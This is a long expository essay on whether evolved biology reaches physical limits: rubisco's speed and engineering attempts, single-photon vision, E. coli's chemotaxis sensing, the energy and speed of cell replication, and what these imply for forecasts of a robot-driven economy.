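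The survey is evidence against the idea that evolution reliably brings each enzyme to its physical limit. It does not refute Cannell's claim that evolved designs are Pareto-optimal, because an enzyme's slowness may be a tradeoff for some other advantage. Testing that claim requires trying to improve an enzyme that seems to perform poorly.

### Rubisco

Rubisco is the enzyme biologists have tried hardest to improve. It attaches carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar, and the product splits into two three-carbon molecules that plants use to build everything else. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria fix about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year this way. Rubisco has two obvious faults, although by Yudkowsky's rule an enzyme so ancient and vital should be excellent. It is slow, which is why it makes up 20 to 50 per cent of the soluble protein in a leaf. It also sometimes attaches oxygen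 instead of carbon dioxide, and the plant then loses energy and carbon processing the by-product.

Rubisco's history explains part of the second fault. According to *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025), the enzyme appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, when the air held more than 100,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide and less than one part per million of oxygen. Before industrialization, the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 200,000 of oxygen.

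Tcherkez, Farquhar and Andrews (2006) argued that rubisco is nevertheless close to the best possible, in *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity, all ribulose bisphosphate carboxylases may be nearly perfectly optimized*. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small and featureless, and rubisco has no pocket that holds either before it reacts. It can favour carbon dioxide only at the transition state, the brief arrangement of atoms partway through the reaction. The more that arrangement resembles the six-carbon molecule about to form, the better the enzyme can distinguish the two gases. But an enzyme that binds such an arrangement tightly also binds the six-carbon molecule tightly, which slows the later steps. A more selective rubisco is therefore slower, and each species should have evolved the compromise that suits its surroundings. Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018)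 acknowledge in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation* that chemists only partly understand the mechanism on which this argument rests.

The evidence for the trade-off was that, across species, more selective rubiscos tended to be slower. Flamholz, Prywes and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Trade-offs between Rubisco Kinetic Parameters*, analyzed data on about 300 rubiscos and found this correlation much weaker than earlier studies had. They still found a strong positive correlation between how efficiently a rubisco captures carbon dioxide and how efficiently it captures oxygen. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants*, which reviews the debate, notes that the rubiscos of red algae and their relatives combine selectivity and speed better than those of green plants do.

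Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*, objected that counting every plant species as an independent case exaggerates any correlation, because related plants inherited similar rubiscos from the same ancestor. After they corrected for this, the strongest trade-off was between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide, and either trait explained only 21 to 37 per cent of the variation in the other. Shared ancestry limited rubisco more than any trade-off did. A later study, *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, concluded that rubisco is still improving, but very slowly. It found that the gene for the enzyme's main component has changed more slowly than 98 per cent of all other genes.

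Comparing species can't settle the dispute, because it covers only rubiscos that have evolved. This limit applies even to the largest survey so far, in which de Pins and colleagues screened about 500 representative rubiscos, mostly from bacteria, and searched most closely among relatives of the fastest. The median rate was 7 reactions a second, against about 79 for other enzymes of central metabolism, and no natural rubisco exceeded about 30. The fastest came mostly from bacteria that live with little oxygen or concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, as the trade-off predicts. De Pins and colleagues also trained a model on the measured rates and applied it to all 68,000 known sequences. It predicted no rate above 26 per second, but this adds little evidence because such a model can hardly predict rates outside the range of its training data.

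### Attempts to improve rubisco

In *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape*, Prywes, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested 8,760 single amino acid changes to a bacterial rubisco, nearly every one possible. They put each mutant into *E. coli* that can grow only if their rubisco works, and used DNA sequencing to see which mutants became more common. About 72 per cent of the changes were harmful. Fewer than 0.14 per cent, about a dozen, seemed to help, but when the team examined 11 improved variants in the test tube, none had a higher kcat, so the cells had probably just made more of the enzyme. A few other mutants had up to three times the affinity for carbon dioxide, but the two that the team could purify were slower, roughly in proportion to their gain in affinity. The trade-off between speed and affinity therefore appears to hold for single changes to this enzyme.

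Engineers have more room to improve an enzyme when it must work in conditions different from those it evolved in. In *In vivo directed evolution of an ultrafast Rubisco from a semianaerobic environment*, McDonald, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) started with one of the fastest natural rubiscos, which has a kcat of 25.8 per second but is severely inhibited by oxygen. They used directed evolution, repeatedly mutating the gene and keeping the variants that performed best. After six rounds with oxygen present, their best mutant was 25 per cent more efficient in air than the natural enzyme, but about 16 per cent less efficient in the nearly oxygen-free conditions where that enzyme evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg call this a changed trade-off, and it is not evidence that the bacterium's own enzyme was badly designed.

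A result from October 2026 is harder to reconcile with optimality. In *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco*, McDonald, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a neural network that rates how well each amino acid fits a protein's shape to choose 49 promising positions in the tobacco enzyme. Of about 400 variants at those positions, 16 per cent became more common under selection, a success rate 1,700 times that of an earlier search through random mutations. The best variant, with a single change at position 391, raised kcat by 29 per cent and catalytic efficiency in air by 43 per cent.

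The mutation replaces the amino acid threonine with isoleucine, which usually takes only a single-letter change in the DNA. It must have arisen in plants many times over the hundreds of millions of years that evolution has had to refine rubisco, yet it is absent from the known rubiscos of vascular plants. Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback in an apparent improvement like this, perhaps in the enzyme's stability or in how it behaves in a living leaf. Growing a plant that depends on the new enzyme would test for one.

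Larger jumps are difficult for engineers too. Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, measured more than 17,000 variants of another fast bacterial rubisco. In one case, a set of three mutations was harmful and so was a fourth on its own, but all four together were beneficial. Natural selection has great trouble finding such combinations, and the team's methods did only somewhat better. A trained model proposed 11 variants with 6 to 12 mutations each, and eight of them did not support growth. One of the best variants had a kcat 25 per cent higher than the starting enzyme's, but it was still about 12 per cent slower than the natural enzyme, because the starting enzyme was a stabilised version that was 30 per cent slower than the natural one.

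These experiments suggest that natural rubiscos are close to the limit set by a real trade-off, though perhaps not exactly at it. The gains so far are some tens of per cent, while the gap to other central enzymes is a factor of about eleven. Nobody has shown that a rubisco of a completely different design would face the same trade-off.

### Designed proteins and enzymes

Engineers can also design proteins from scratch. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models can do this by reasoning and writing code. The main test was to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion,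 a specialised design model, had reported 19 per cent. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 70 per cent of the 182 new versions bound.

Binding is easier than catalysis. A binding protein has to fit and hold one stable shape, whereas an enzyme has to bind the transition state, which exists for less than a trillionth of a second, far more tightly than it binds the substrate, and then release the product. *Capturing the free energy of transition state stabilization* gives a way to compare the two. An enzyme's affinity for the transition state is at least kcat/KM divided by the rate constant of the reaction without the enzyme. For OMP decarboxylase, this minimum is above 10²² per molar, according to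 *An Enzyme with High Catalytic Proficiency Utilizes Distal Site Substrate Binding Energy*. An antibody that binds its target exceptionally well has an affinity of about 10¹² per molar.

Designed enzymes have nevertheless caught up with average natural ones in at least one case. In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025) designed enzymes for a reaction that chemists often use as a test and for which no natural enzyme evolved. The best had a kcat of 30 per second and a kcat/KM above 10⁵. Both are about the same as the medians in Bar-Even and colleagues' survey, though the kcat/KM is roughly a thousand times below the diffusion limit. Earlier designs had needed many rounds of laboratory evolution to get that far. The reaction is easy, however. Without an enzyme, half of the starting material reacts within about a week, compared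 with 78 million years for the reaction that OMP decarboxylase speeds up.

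## How close eyes and bacteria come to the limits of sensing

An enzyme at the diffusion limit works only as fast as random motion brings it molecules. Random arrival also limits the senses. Light arrives as separate photons and a smell as separate molecules, at irregular moments, so even a perfect detector counts a slightly different number each time. If the average count is n, it typically varies by √n, so the relative error is 1/√n. A detector that counts 100 photons can measure brightness to within about 10 per cent, and one that counts 10,000 to within 1 per cent. A better design can bring a detector closer to this minimum error, but only more photons, or more time to collect them, can lower the minimum.

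### The dimmest visible flash

In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne at Columbia University measured how much light a person needs to see a flash. The subjects adapted to complete darkness, then reported whether they saw green flashes lasting a thousandth of a second. The flashes appeared 20 degrees to one side of where the subjects were looking, so the light fell on a part of the retina rich in rods, the cells that detect dim light. Each brightness came up about 50 times. Shlaer saw 4 per cent of the flashes when an average of 37 photons reached the eye, 54 per cent when the average was 93, and 94 per cent when it was 149.

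The steepness of this rise shows how many photons the rods must absorb. If they absorb m photons on average, the chance that they absorb exactly k is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. Suppose Shlaer saw a flash whenever his rods absorbed at least seven photons, and they absorbed 7.4 per cent of the light. The formula then gives hit rates of 2, 54 and 92 per cent, close to the observed rates. If one photon had been enough, the rates would have risen much more gradually, from 27 to 54 to 71 per cent. Across the three experimenters, the best-fitting threshold was five to seven photons. On this account, a person sees a flash on one trial and misses it on the next mainly because the light varies. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, describes this as a less widely appreciated result of the experiment.

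The threshold is less certain, because the calculation assumes that the eye and brain add no noise. *Seeing single photons* (Holmes, 2016) reports that two Dutch researchers working at about the same time put the threshold at one or two photons. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* (Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila, 2017) gives a range of estimates from a few photons to several tens.

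Hecht's experiment shows more firmly that a rod responds to a single photon. His flashes fell on about 500 rods, so the chance that any two of the seven absorbed photons shared a rod was about 21/500, or 4 per cent. In the 1970s, researchers confirmed the single-photon response by recording an electrical pulse from single toad rods for each photon.

### From one rod to the whole eye

A sensitive rod doesn't make the whole eye equally sensitive. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, give figures from which one can work out the losses at 18 degrees from the centre of gaze. About 45 per cent of the photons that enter the eye reach the retina, and rods cover about 54 per cent of the area there. A rod absorbs 84 per cent of the photons that strike it, and 67 per cent of those trigger a signal. A rod therefore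 responds to 56 per cent of the photons that strike it, but the eye responds to only

0.45 × 0.54 × 0.84 × 0.67 ≈ 14 per cent

of the photons that enter it. Other estimates range from Hecht's 7 per cent or so to about 30 per cent.

In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues tested whether a person can notice one of these signals. They used a crystal that occasionally splits one photon into two. One of the pair went to a camera and the other towards the subject's eye. When the camera detected exactly one photon, the experimenters knew that at most one was on its way to the eye. In each trial, the subject heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart and had to say which had come with the light.

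Three men in their twenties completed 30,767 trials, and the camera detected exactly one photon in 2,420 of them. The men chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of those 2,420 trials, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were right in 60 per cent of the 242 trials in which they felt most confident.

Even a perfect observer would have scored close to chance. Only about 20 per cent of the photons reached the eye. Tinsley and colleagues assumed that 30 per cent of those triggered a rod, so only 6 per cent of the trials would have produced a signal in the retina. Someone who noticed every signal and guessed on the other trials would score 53 per cent. If only 14 per cent of the photons that reached the eye triggered a rod, as calculated above, the best possible score would be 51.4 per cent, slightly below the score that the subjects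 achieved.

The evidence that people can see single photons is weak. Subjects who were only guessing would have scored this well about 5 per cent of the time, or 1.4 per cent when Tinsley and colleagues added a second experiment with ordinary dim light. The subjects scored 50.5 per cent when the camera detected nothing and almost no photons were on their way to the eye, and their score on the single-photon trials was only about one standard error higher. Holmes, who was working on a similar experiment, objected that the confident answers were too accurate to fit the rest of the data. Those answers made up a tenth of the trials but about 24 of the 39 correct answers above chance. Kilpeläinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had repeated the experiment with more trials and that subjects did no better than chance, but they had not yet published the details.

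Noise in the retina could explain why people would miss single photons. The light-sensitive pigment in a rod occasionally activates without any light, and a nerve cell that pools signals from thousands of rods can't distinguish this false alarm from a real photon. Recordings from monkey retinas fitted a model in which one pathway passes on a signal only if two or more photons arrive together within a pool of about 2,000 rods. This threshold removes most of the noise, but also most of the signals from lone photons. Five human observers behaved as if they relied on this pathway, with a further threshold in the brain. They were far from the physical limit at telling a flash from darkness, but close to it at telling which of two dim flashes was brighter.

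### Whether the retina is badly designed

In vertebrates, light passes through the retina's nerve cells before it reaches the rods and cones that detect it. The nerve fibres leave through a hole at the back of the eye, and this creates a blind spot because the hole has no detectors. Octopuses evolved eyes independently, and their nerve fibres run behind the detectors, so they have no blind spot. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, call this "the more sensible design" and treat the vertebrate layout as an accident that evolution has been unable to correct. Eye development supports their view, since the vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain, which leaves its detectors facing away from the light, whereas the octopus retina forms from folded skin.

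Defenders of the vertebrate retina argue that its nerve layers block little light and that its rods and cones sit close to the tissue that supplies and maintains them. In 2007, Kristian Franze and colleagues found that Müller cells, support cells that run through the retina, carry light past the nerve cells much as optical fibres do. Rods and cones use a lot of oxygen and constantly rebuild their light-sensitive ends. A dark layer of tissue behind them digests the waste and restores used pigment, and behind that is a dense network of blood vessels. If these layers were in front of the rods and cones, they would block the light.

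Müller cells reduce the harm from the vertebrate layout, but an octopus needs no such light guides because it has no nerve layers in the way. In the fovea, the small area that people use for reading, the nerve layers lie off to the side, which suggests that they do some harm elsewhere. The argument from supply is stronger, but octopuses restore their pigment by other means, so it shows only that the layout suits vertebrate rods and cones, which may have come to depend on it. Either way, the layout does little harm, as with the giraffe's nerve. The blind spot takes up roughly 0.2 per cent of the retina, and the other eye covers the gap.

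### Whether eyes work at optical and quantum limits

Cannell's claim that eyes work at optical and quantum limits, down to the detection of single photons, is nearly true of rods and of people comparing two dim flashes, but not of the whole eye. A rod misses fewer than half of the photons that strike it, while the whole eye misses most photons and probably can't signal the arrival of a single one.

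The claim about optics holds only in bright light. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, blurs details smaller than an angle of about 1.22λ/d, where λ is the wavelength and d the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 2.5 millimetres wide, this is about a sixtieth of a degree, which is about the finest detail a person with normal sight can make out. In the dark, the observers in Kilpeläinen and colleagues' study had pupils about 8 millimetres wide, which would allow details three times finer. But at that width flaws in the eye's lens blur the image, and rods pool their signals, so people see less detail in the dark.

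An ideal eye could detect about seven times as many of the photons that reach it as the human eye does. Engineers have already made up most of that difference. The camera in Tinsley and colleagues' experiment detected about 95 per cent of the photons that reached it, though it also produced a false detection in about 4 per cent of exposures. Engineers can also build machines that collect more light. A telescope with an 8-metre mirror gathers a million times as much as an 8-millimetre pupil, so a machine could see fainter objects than even a perfect eye could.

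### How accurately a bacterium can measure a concentration

Bacteria count molecules rather than photons. *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second and then tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one. If the concentration of an attractive substance is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble and so gradually drifts towards the source. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

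In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell could measure a concentration. Let a be the cell's radius and c the number of molecules per unit of volume. At any moment, about a³c molecules are close enough to count. Diffusion replaces them with new ones in about a²/D seconds, where D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly the molecules spread. In a time T, the cell can therefore take about DT/a² separate samples. Multiplying the two gives DacT molecules in all, so the relative error is about

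1/√(DacT).

For example, suppose an *E. coli* cell with a radius of 0.5 micrometres is swimming in a solution of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it. D is about 800 square micrometres a second. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, a cubic micrometre contains about 600 molecules. In one second, DacT comes to 800 × 0.5 × 600 × 1, or 240,000, and the error is about 0.2 per cent. If the concentration rises by 1 per cent every tenth of a millimetre, it also changes by about 0.2 per cent over the 20 or so micrometres that the cell covers in a one-second run. So even a perfect sensor could barely detect whether the cell was heading the right way.

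Berg and Purcell noticed that real runs last only slightly longer than a perfect sensor would need to detect the change. They concluded that the bacterium's sensing is nearly optimal, and most researchers in the field agreed for almost 50 years.

### How far *E. coli* falls short

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found a flaw in that argument. A cell doesn't have to judge its direction correctly on every run, because a slight bias adds up over many runs. Simulated cells with the measured properties of *E. coli* climbed a gradient whose signal-to-noise ratio was about 35 times lower than the minimum Berg and Purcell assumed. The length of the runs is therefore not evidence that the sensor is nearly perfect.

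Mattingly and colleagues measured the sensor directly. When an attractant binds to the cell's receptors, an enzyme called CheA becomes less active, and the cell tumbles less often. The team tracked this activity in single cells with fluorescent labels on two proteins that CheA influences. They raised and lowered the concentration of the attractant aspartate slightly to measure the response, and held it constant to measure the noise. They also tracked swimming cells to find out how the concentration normally changes around a cell. From these data, they calculated how much a perfect observer could learn each second about how fast the concentration was changing, either from the arriving molecules or from the activity of CheA.

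In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4 per cent of the information available from the arriving molecules. In the steepest gradient, the share rose to about 10 per cent, because the signal there is so strong that even a poor sensor does fairly well. The team estimates that even cells at the 95th percentile come only about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell. The shortfall arises mainly inside the cell, where CheA's activity drifts randomly over about ten seconds by much more than the irregular arrival of molecules can explain.

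The speed at which a cell climbs a gradient grows with the square root of this information. With a perfect sensor, *E. coli* could therefore climb shallow gradients about eight times faster without swimming any faster. The same group had earlier found that *E. coli* makes good use of the little information it collects, climbing at close to the highest speed that this information allows.

Other bacteria may be similar. An earlier study put the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* within a factor of about 6 of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues argue that the study set the limit about 90 times too low, because it assumed that the cell restarts its measurement every tenth of a second.

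Mattingly and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. The cell must work over a wide range of concentrations, which makes it less responsive when attractant is abundant. It packs its receptors tightly to amplify weak signals, and this probably adds noise. A cell limited only by the arrival of molecules would do better to spread its receptors evenly over its surface. A more accurate sensor might also use more energy than the accuracy is worth, or make the cell worse at other tasks, such as staying where food is most concentrated. Laboratory strains may not need such accuracy, because researchers have long selected them in steep gradients. Weak selection is an unlikely explanation, since bacterial populations are large enough to preserve very small advantages.

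In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) finds the study compelling but wants more detailed simulations of the cell's chemistry to test it. Endres also cites earlier work suggesting that chemotaxis works well even with poor information, and that noise may help bacteria explore places where food is patchy. If so, *E. coli* could be Pareto-optimal and still sense a hundred times less than physics allows. Mattingly and colleagues propose looking for single cells or mutants that come close to the limit. Finding one would show that resource demands or competing tasks hold *E. coli* back, rather than an unavoidable limit of its sensor. They think it may be possible to evolve or engineer a microscopic swimmer that climbs gradients much faster.

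## The energy and time a cell needs to copy itself

*E. coli* copies itself faster than any machine engineers have built. In a warm, rich broth, one cell becomes two in about 20 minutes. Some forecasters take this as evidence that machines could one day multiply as fast. Others argue that cells already use about as little energy to copy themselves as physics allows, so no machine will do much better.

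### A factory that builds itself

A bacterium keeps its instructions in DNA, a long chain of four kinds of unit called bases. Enzymes copy stretches of DNA into RNA. Ribosomes, large molecular machines made of RNA and protein, then read the RNA and join amino acids into proteins in the order it specifies. Proteins do most of the cell's other work, such as taking in food, making ATP and copying the DNA. Ribosomes also make the proteins needed to build new ribosomes.

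The DNA of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of about 9 million bits, or just over a megabyte. Building a new cell takes far more parts than that. Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, estimates that it takes 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links between amino acids, if all the cell's dry matter is protein. A ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, so about 67,000 ribosomes must work at once to finish in 20 minutes.

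Copying the DNA takes longer than a fast-growing cell takes to double. Two sets of enzymes start at the same point on the circular chromosome and move apart at about 1,000 bases a second, so they need almost 40 minutes. A fast-growing cell starts the next round of copying before the last one ends, so its daughters inherit DNA that is already partly copied. Ribosomes set a firmer limit. Each contains about 7,500 amino acids, so a ribosome needs about six minutes to make the protein for another one. No cell that relies on such ribosomes could double faster than that, even if it made nothing else.

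The 20-minute doubling time also depends on the broth, which supplies ready-made amino acids. On sugar and mineral salts alone, *E. coli* takes about an hour. No population can grow at its top speed for long, since the descendants of a single cell doubling every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth after 44 hours. Larger organisms reproduce more slowly. The figures below for animals and robots come from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025).

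| Replicator | Doubling time | What it grows from |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in broth | 20 minutes | Amino acids and sugar |
| *E. coli* on simple food | about 1 hour | Sugar and mineral salts |
| Many single-celled algae | less than a day | Sunlight, air, water and minerals |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | a day or two | Sunlight, air, water and minerals |
| Fruit flies | days | Other organisms |
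| Rats | 6 weeks | Other organisms |
| Robots | 6 years, most recently | Products of the whole human economy |

### Synthetic cells in 2026

No machine yet copies itself from raw materials. Engineers' closest attempt is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. They packed nonliving ingredients into a membrane, and the resulting cell grew, copied its DNA and divided. In Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026), Jack Szostak, who studies the origins of life, calls it "an impressive step" and says he knows of no other artificial cell built from biological components that has got this far.

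SpudCell's genome has 90,000 base pairs, spread over seven pieces of DNA. Biologists had guessed that a living cell might need only 113,000, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*. Natural cells use an internal scaffold to divide, but SpudCell crowds proteins onto its membrane until the stress splits it. SpudCell can also undergo a simple form of selection: when researchers introduced a genetic change that made some cells grow faster, those cells outcompeted the originals within five generations.

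However, SpudCell's genome lacks the instructions for making ribosomes, so the researchers supply them from *E. coli*, along with nutrients and membrane material. Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* that the cells falter after five divisions. Each cell may have too few ribosomes by then. Loss of genes may also contribute, because only about 30 per cent of the cells still have the whole genome, as expected if about a fifth of the complete cells lost a piece at each division. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who did not work on the project, thinks that full self-replication is still far off.

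### The least heat a dividing cell must release

England, a physicist then at MIT, asked how much heat a cell must release to copy itself. Any process could in principle run backwards, and the second law of thermodynamics links the heat it releases to how unlikely the reverse is:

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(P₁/P₂).

Q is the heat released, and ΔS is the change in the disorder of the cell and its food, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. P₁ is the probability that the process happens in a given time, and P₂ is the probability that it then reverses in the same amount of time.

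The simplest example is an RNA molecule that researchers evolved in the laboratory. It copies itself by joining two pieces with a single bond, and its numbers double in an hour. Left alone, such a bond would break in about four years, or 35,000 hours. If ΔS is negligible, each copy must release at least kT ln 35,000, or about 10 kT, of heat. The reaction releases about 16 kT, which is close to the minimum. The minimum is higher for a more durable bond. In DNA, the same bond would last about 30 million years, so the minimum would be 26 kT. That is more than the reaction releases, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed.

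For a bacterium, P₂ is the probability that one of two cells turns back into the food it came from. Nobody can measure this, so England instead used the probability that all the peptide bonds in a cell break, given that a single bond lasts about 600 years. By this estimate, a cell that divides in 20 minutes must release at least about 42 kT of heat per bond. *E. coli* releases about 220 kT per bond, just over five times as much.

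That factor of five is very uncertain. England's preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), used a different model of how a cell falls apart and put the minimum at 75 kT, which brought *E. coli* within a factor of three of it. England thinks the true minimum is higher still, because the calculation ignores how unlikely it is for carbon dioxide to turn back into oxygen. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) argues that a cell's death can't be treated as its birth in reverse, even for a rough bound. It also points out that a cell gives off heat just by staying alive.

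The minimum could also be lower than England's figure. An enzyme that speeds up a reaction also speeds up its reverse, as England notes for DNA, and cells contain enzymes that cut proteins far faster than once in 600 years. The general relation is better supported than the estimate for bacteria, since *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) derived it again from different assumptions.

England's result barely limits how fast a cell can divide, because the minimum heat depends on speed only through a logarithm. By the published formula, a cell that divided in 2 minutes instead of 20 would have to release only about 5 kT more per bond. England writes that the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat. The speeds of its chemical reactions, such as those in the ribosome, probably limit its growth much more. In MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium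 grow*, England adds that evolution is unlikely to have pushed growth to its most efficient rate, because a bacterium has many other tasks.

### The energy cost of each amino acid

*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares protein synthesis with the Landauer limit. A ribosome selects each amino acid from 20 kinds in the surrounding liquid, and narrowing 20 possibilities to one takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The cell uses four ATP per amino acid, two to attach it to a carrier molecule and two to add it to the chain. This is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 26 times the minimum, which the paper's abstract rounds to "about an order of magnitude". Copying DNA is further from the limit, as a cell uses 12 ATP per base, 165 times the minimum of kT ln 4.

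These ratios probably make cells look more wasteful than they are, because the minimum leaves out the energy needed to gather scattered molecules into a chain. Treating every molecule as distinguishable is a rough way to include part of this energy, and it lowers both ratios to about 16. But the figure of 26 covers only the ribosome's own work. The smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy for each amino acid that ends up in a new cell, because most of their protein synthesis replaces damaged proteins.

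Protein synthesis still uses very little energy by engineering standards. The best supercomputers of the time used about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an operation on a single bit, more than a million times what a cell uses to add one amino acid to a protein. Kempes and colleagues caution that natural selection may not explain this efficiency, since any chemical process that did the same job might be about as efficient.

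### Whether cells are Pareto-optimal

Cannell used figures like these to argue that cells are Pareto-optimal, and applied the claim to speed as well as energy. If no machine can do everything a cell does and also copy itself much faster, advanced nanotechnology will be little more than bioengineering.

Cannell's main calculation starts from an estimate that *E. coli* uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself. Dividing this energy by the Landauer limit gives

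(1.4 × 10⁻¹³ × 2,400) / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 10¹¹ bits.

This is the most bits the cell could erase with the energy it uses. Showing that the cell is efficient also requires knowing how many bits it has to erase. Cannell cited a published estimate of the information in a cell, which was within about a factor of ten of this maximum, and concluded that the cell works near the limit.

That estimate assigned 32 bits of position to every atom. Critics replied that a working cell doesn't need such precision, since most of its molecules drift, and that its genome holds only about 10⁷ bits. Cannell conceded that the estimate was too high, perhaps by one or a few orders of magnitude, but answered that a cell has to spend energy arranging matter, however short the instructions are. Each amino acid in a new protein could have been a different one, so choosing it counts as erasing information.

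Cannell is right about this, but the argument implies a smaller number than 10¹¹. Choosing one amino acid out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so 1.6 billion of them take about 7 billion bits. The cell uses about 16 times the minimum energy for that many bits by Cannell's energy figure, and about 75 times by England's larger figure for heat. Allowing for gathering the amino acids would narrow the gap somewhat. Cells seem to have some room for improvement even by Cannell's standard, which counts only differences of at least a factor of ten, but far less than the size of the genome suggests.

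Another critic pointed out that one ATP carries almost 30 times the Landauer energy, so even a step that uses a single ATP could in principle use much less energy. Cannell answered that the Landauer limit applies to unreliable bits, and that reliable operations need roughly 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the limit and twice the energy of an ATP. Reliability does require an energy barrier against thermal noise, which has to be about 14 kT high, or 20 times the Landauer limit, to keep the chance of an error near one in a million. But a machine that raises and lowers the barrier slowly enough can recover most of that energy, so Cannell's figure is a practical limit for fast devices rather than a law of physics.

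Cannell also challenged the critics to name an operation in the cell that is far from optimal. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* says that cells copy DNA "using near minimal energy", but DNA copying is a candidate, because it uses 165 times the simplest minimum. Some of the extra energy probably makes the copying more accurate. Saving it would hardly change the cell's total energy use, because copying the genome takes less than 2 per cent as much ATP as making the proteins.

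The critics also suggested that a machine could do without much of what a cell contains, such as its many copies of the same information. Cannell compared these copies to data in a computer chip, which has to be in several places at once while the chip works on it. Cannell added that the least redundant replicator already exists, namely the virus. However, a virus depends on a cell to copy it.

A machine built for another purpose, such as making fuel in a tank, also doesn't need to search for food or survive a drought. Cannell replied that human purposes are irrelevant, because the claim is only that cells are optimal at what cells do. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim much less useful for forecasting. A replicator could be worse than *E. coli* at what cells do and still make far more fuel. The claim about speed is weaker than the one about energy, since England's bound would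 allow a cell to divide many times faster. Still, nobody has produced a working design for a faster replicator.

### Biological growth rates in forecasts of a robot economy

Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, ask how fast an economy could grow if robots run by AI did all the physical work, including building more robots and factories. They base their initial estimate on economics rather than biology. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so they would need about two years to match that value. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to about a year, although elsewhere in their report they put it at "a few years".

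They use biology to estimate how fast an economy could eventually grow. Because bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy, they look at animals with brains, and conclude from fruit flies and rats that doubling in days or weeks is a reasonable upper limit on speed. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources might impose.

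A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* objected that biology gives a lower bound on the possible speed, not an upper one. The commenter is right, because flies show only that something with a brain and muscles can double in number within days.

Flies don't prove that a robot economy could grow that fast, because they eat other organisms, which have already made the proteins, fats and sugars that a fly needs. Algae and duckweed are better evidence, because they start from raw materials and still double in a day or two. But they need only about twenty elements, which reach them as gases or dissolved in water, while a robot factory needs steel, copper, plastics, magnets and computer chips, each with its own mines, refineries and factories. The whole system can't keep doubling faster than its slowest essential part, just as SpudCell can't keep dividing without a supply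 of ribosomes. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure could hold growth back in this way. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build.

Energy could be another such part. One reader of the LessWrong version pointed out that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make its successor's solar panels, which takes on the order of a year with current panels. Another replied that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days, so no law of physics requires such a long wait. Both can be right, because duckweed's speed comes partly from having thin leaves that are mostly water and take little energy to make. To come close to that speed, engineers would have to make solar collectors with almost as little energy.

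Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will be a lasting obstacle, because past economies found substitutes or better ways of mining. They add that the human body proves that a capable worker can be made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. But humans take well over a decade to grow up, and human populations have rarely doubled in less than about 20 years. No organism combines the growth rate of a fly with the abilities of a person, so biology doesn't prove that a machine could have both.

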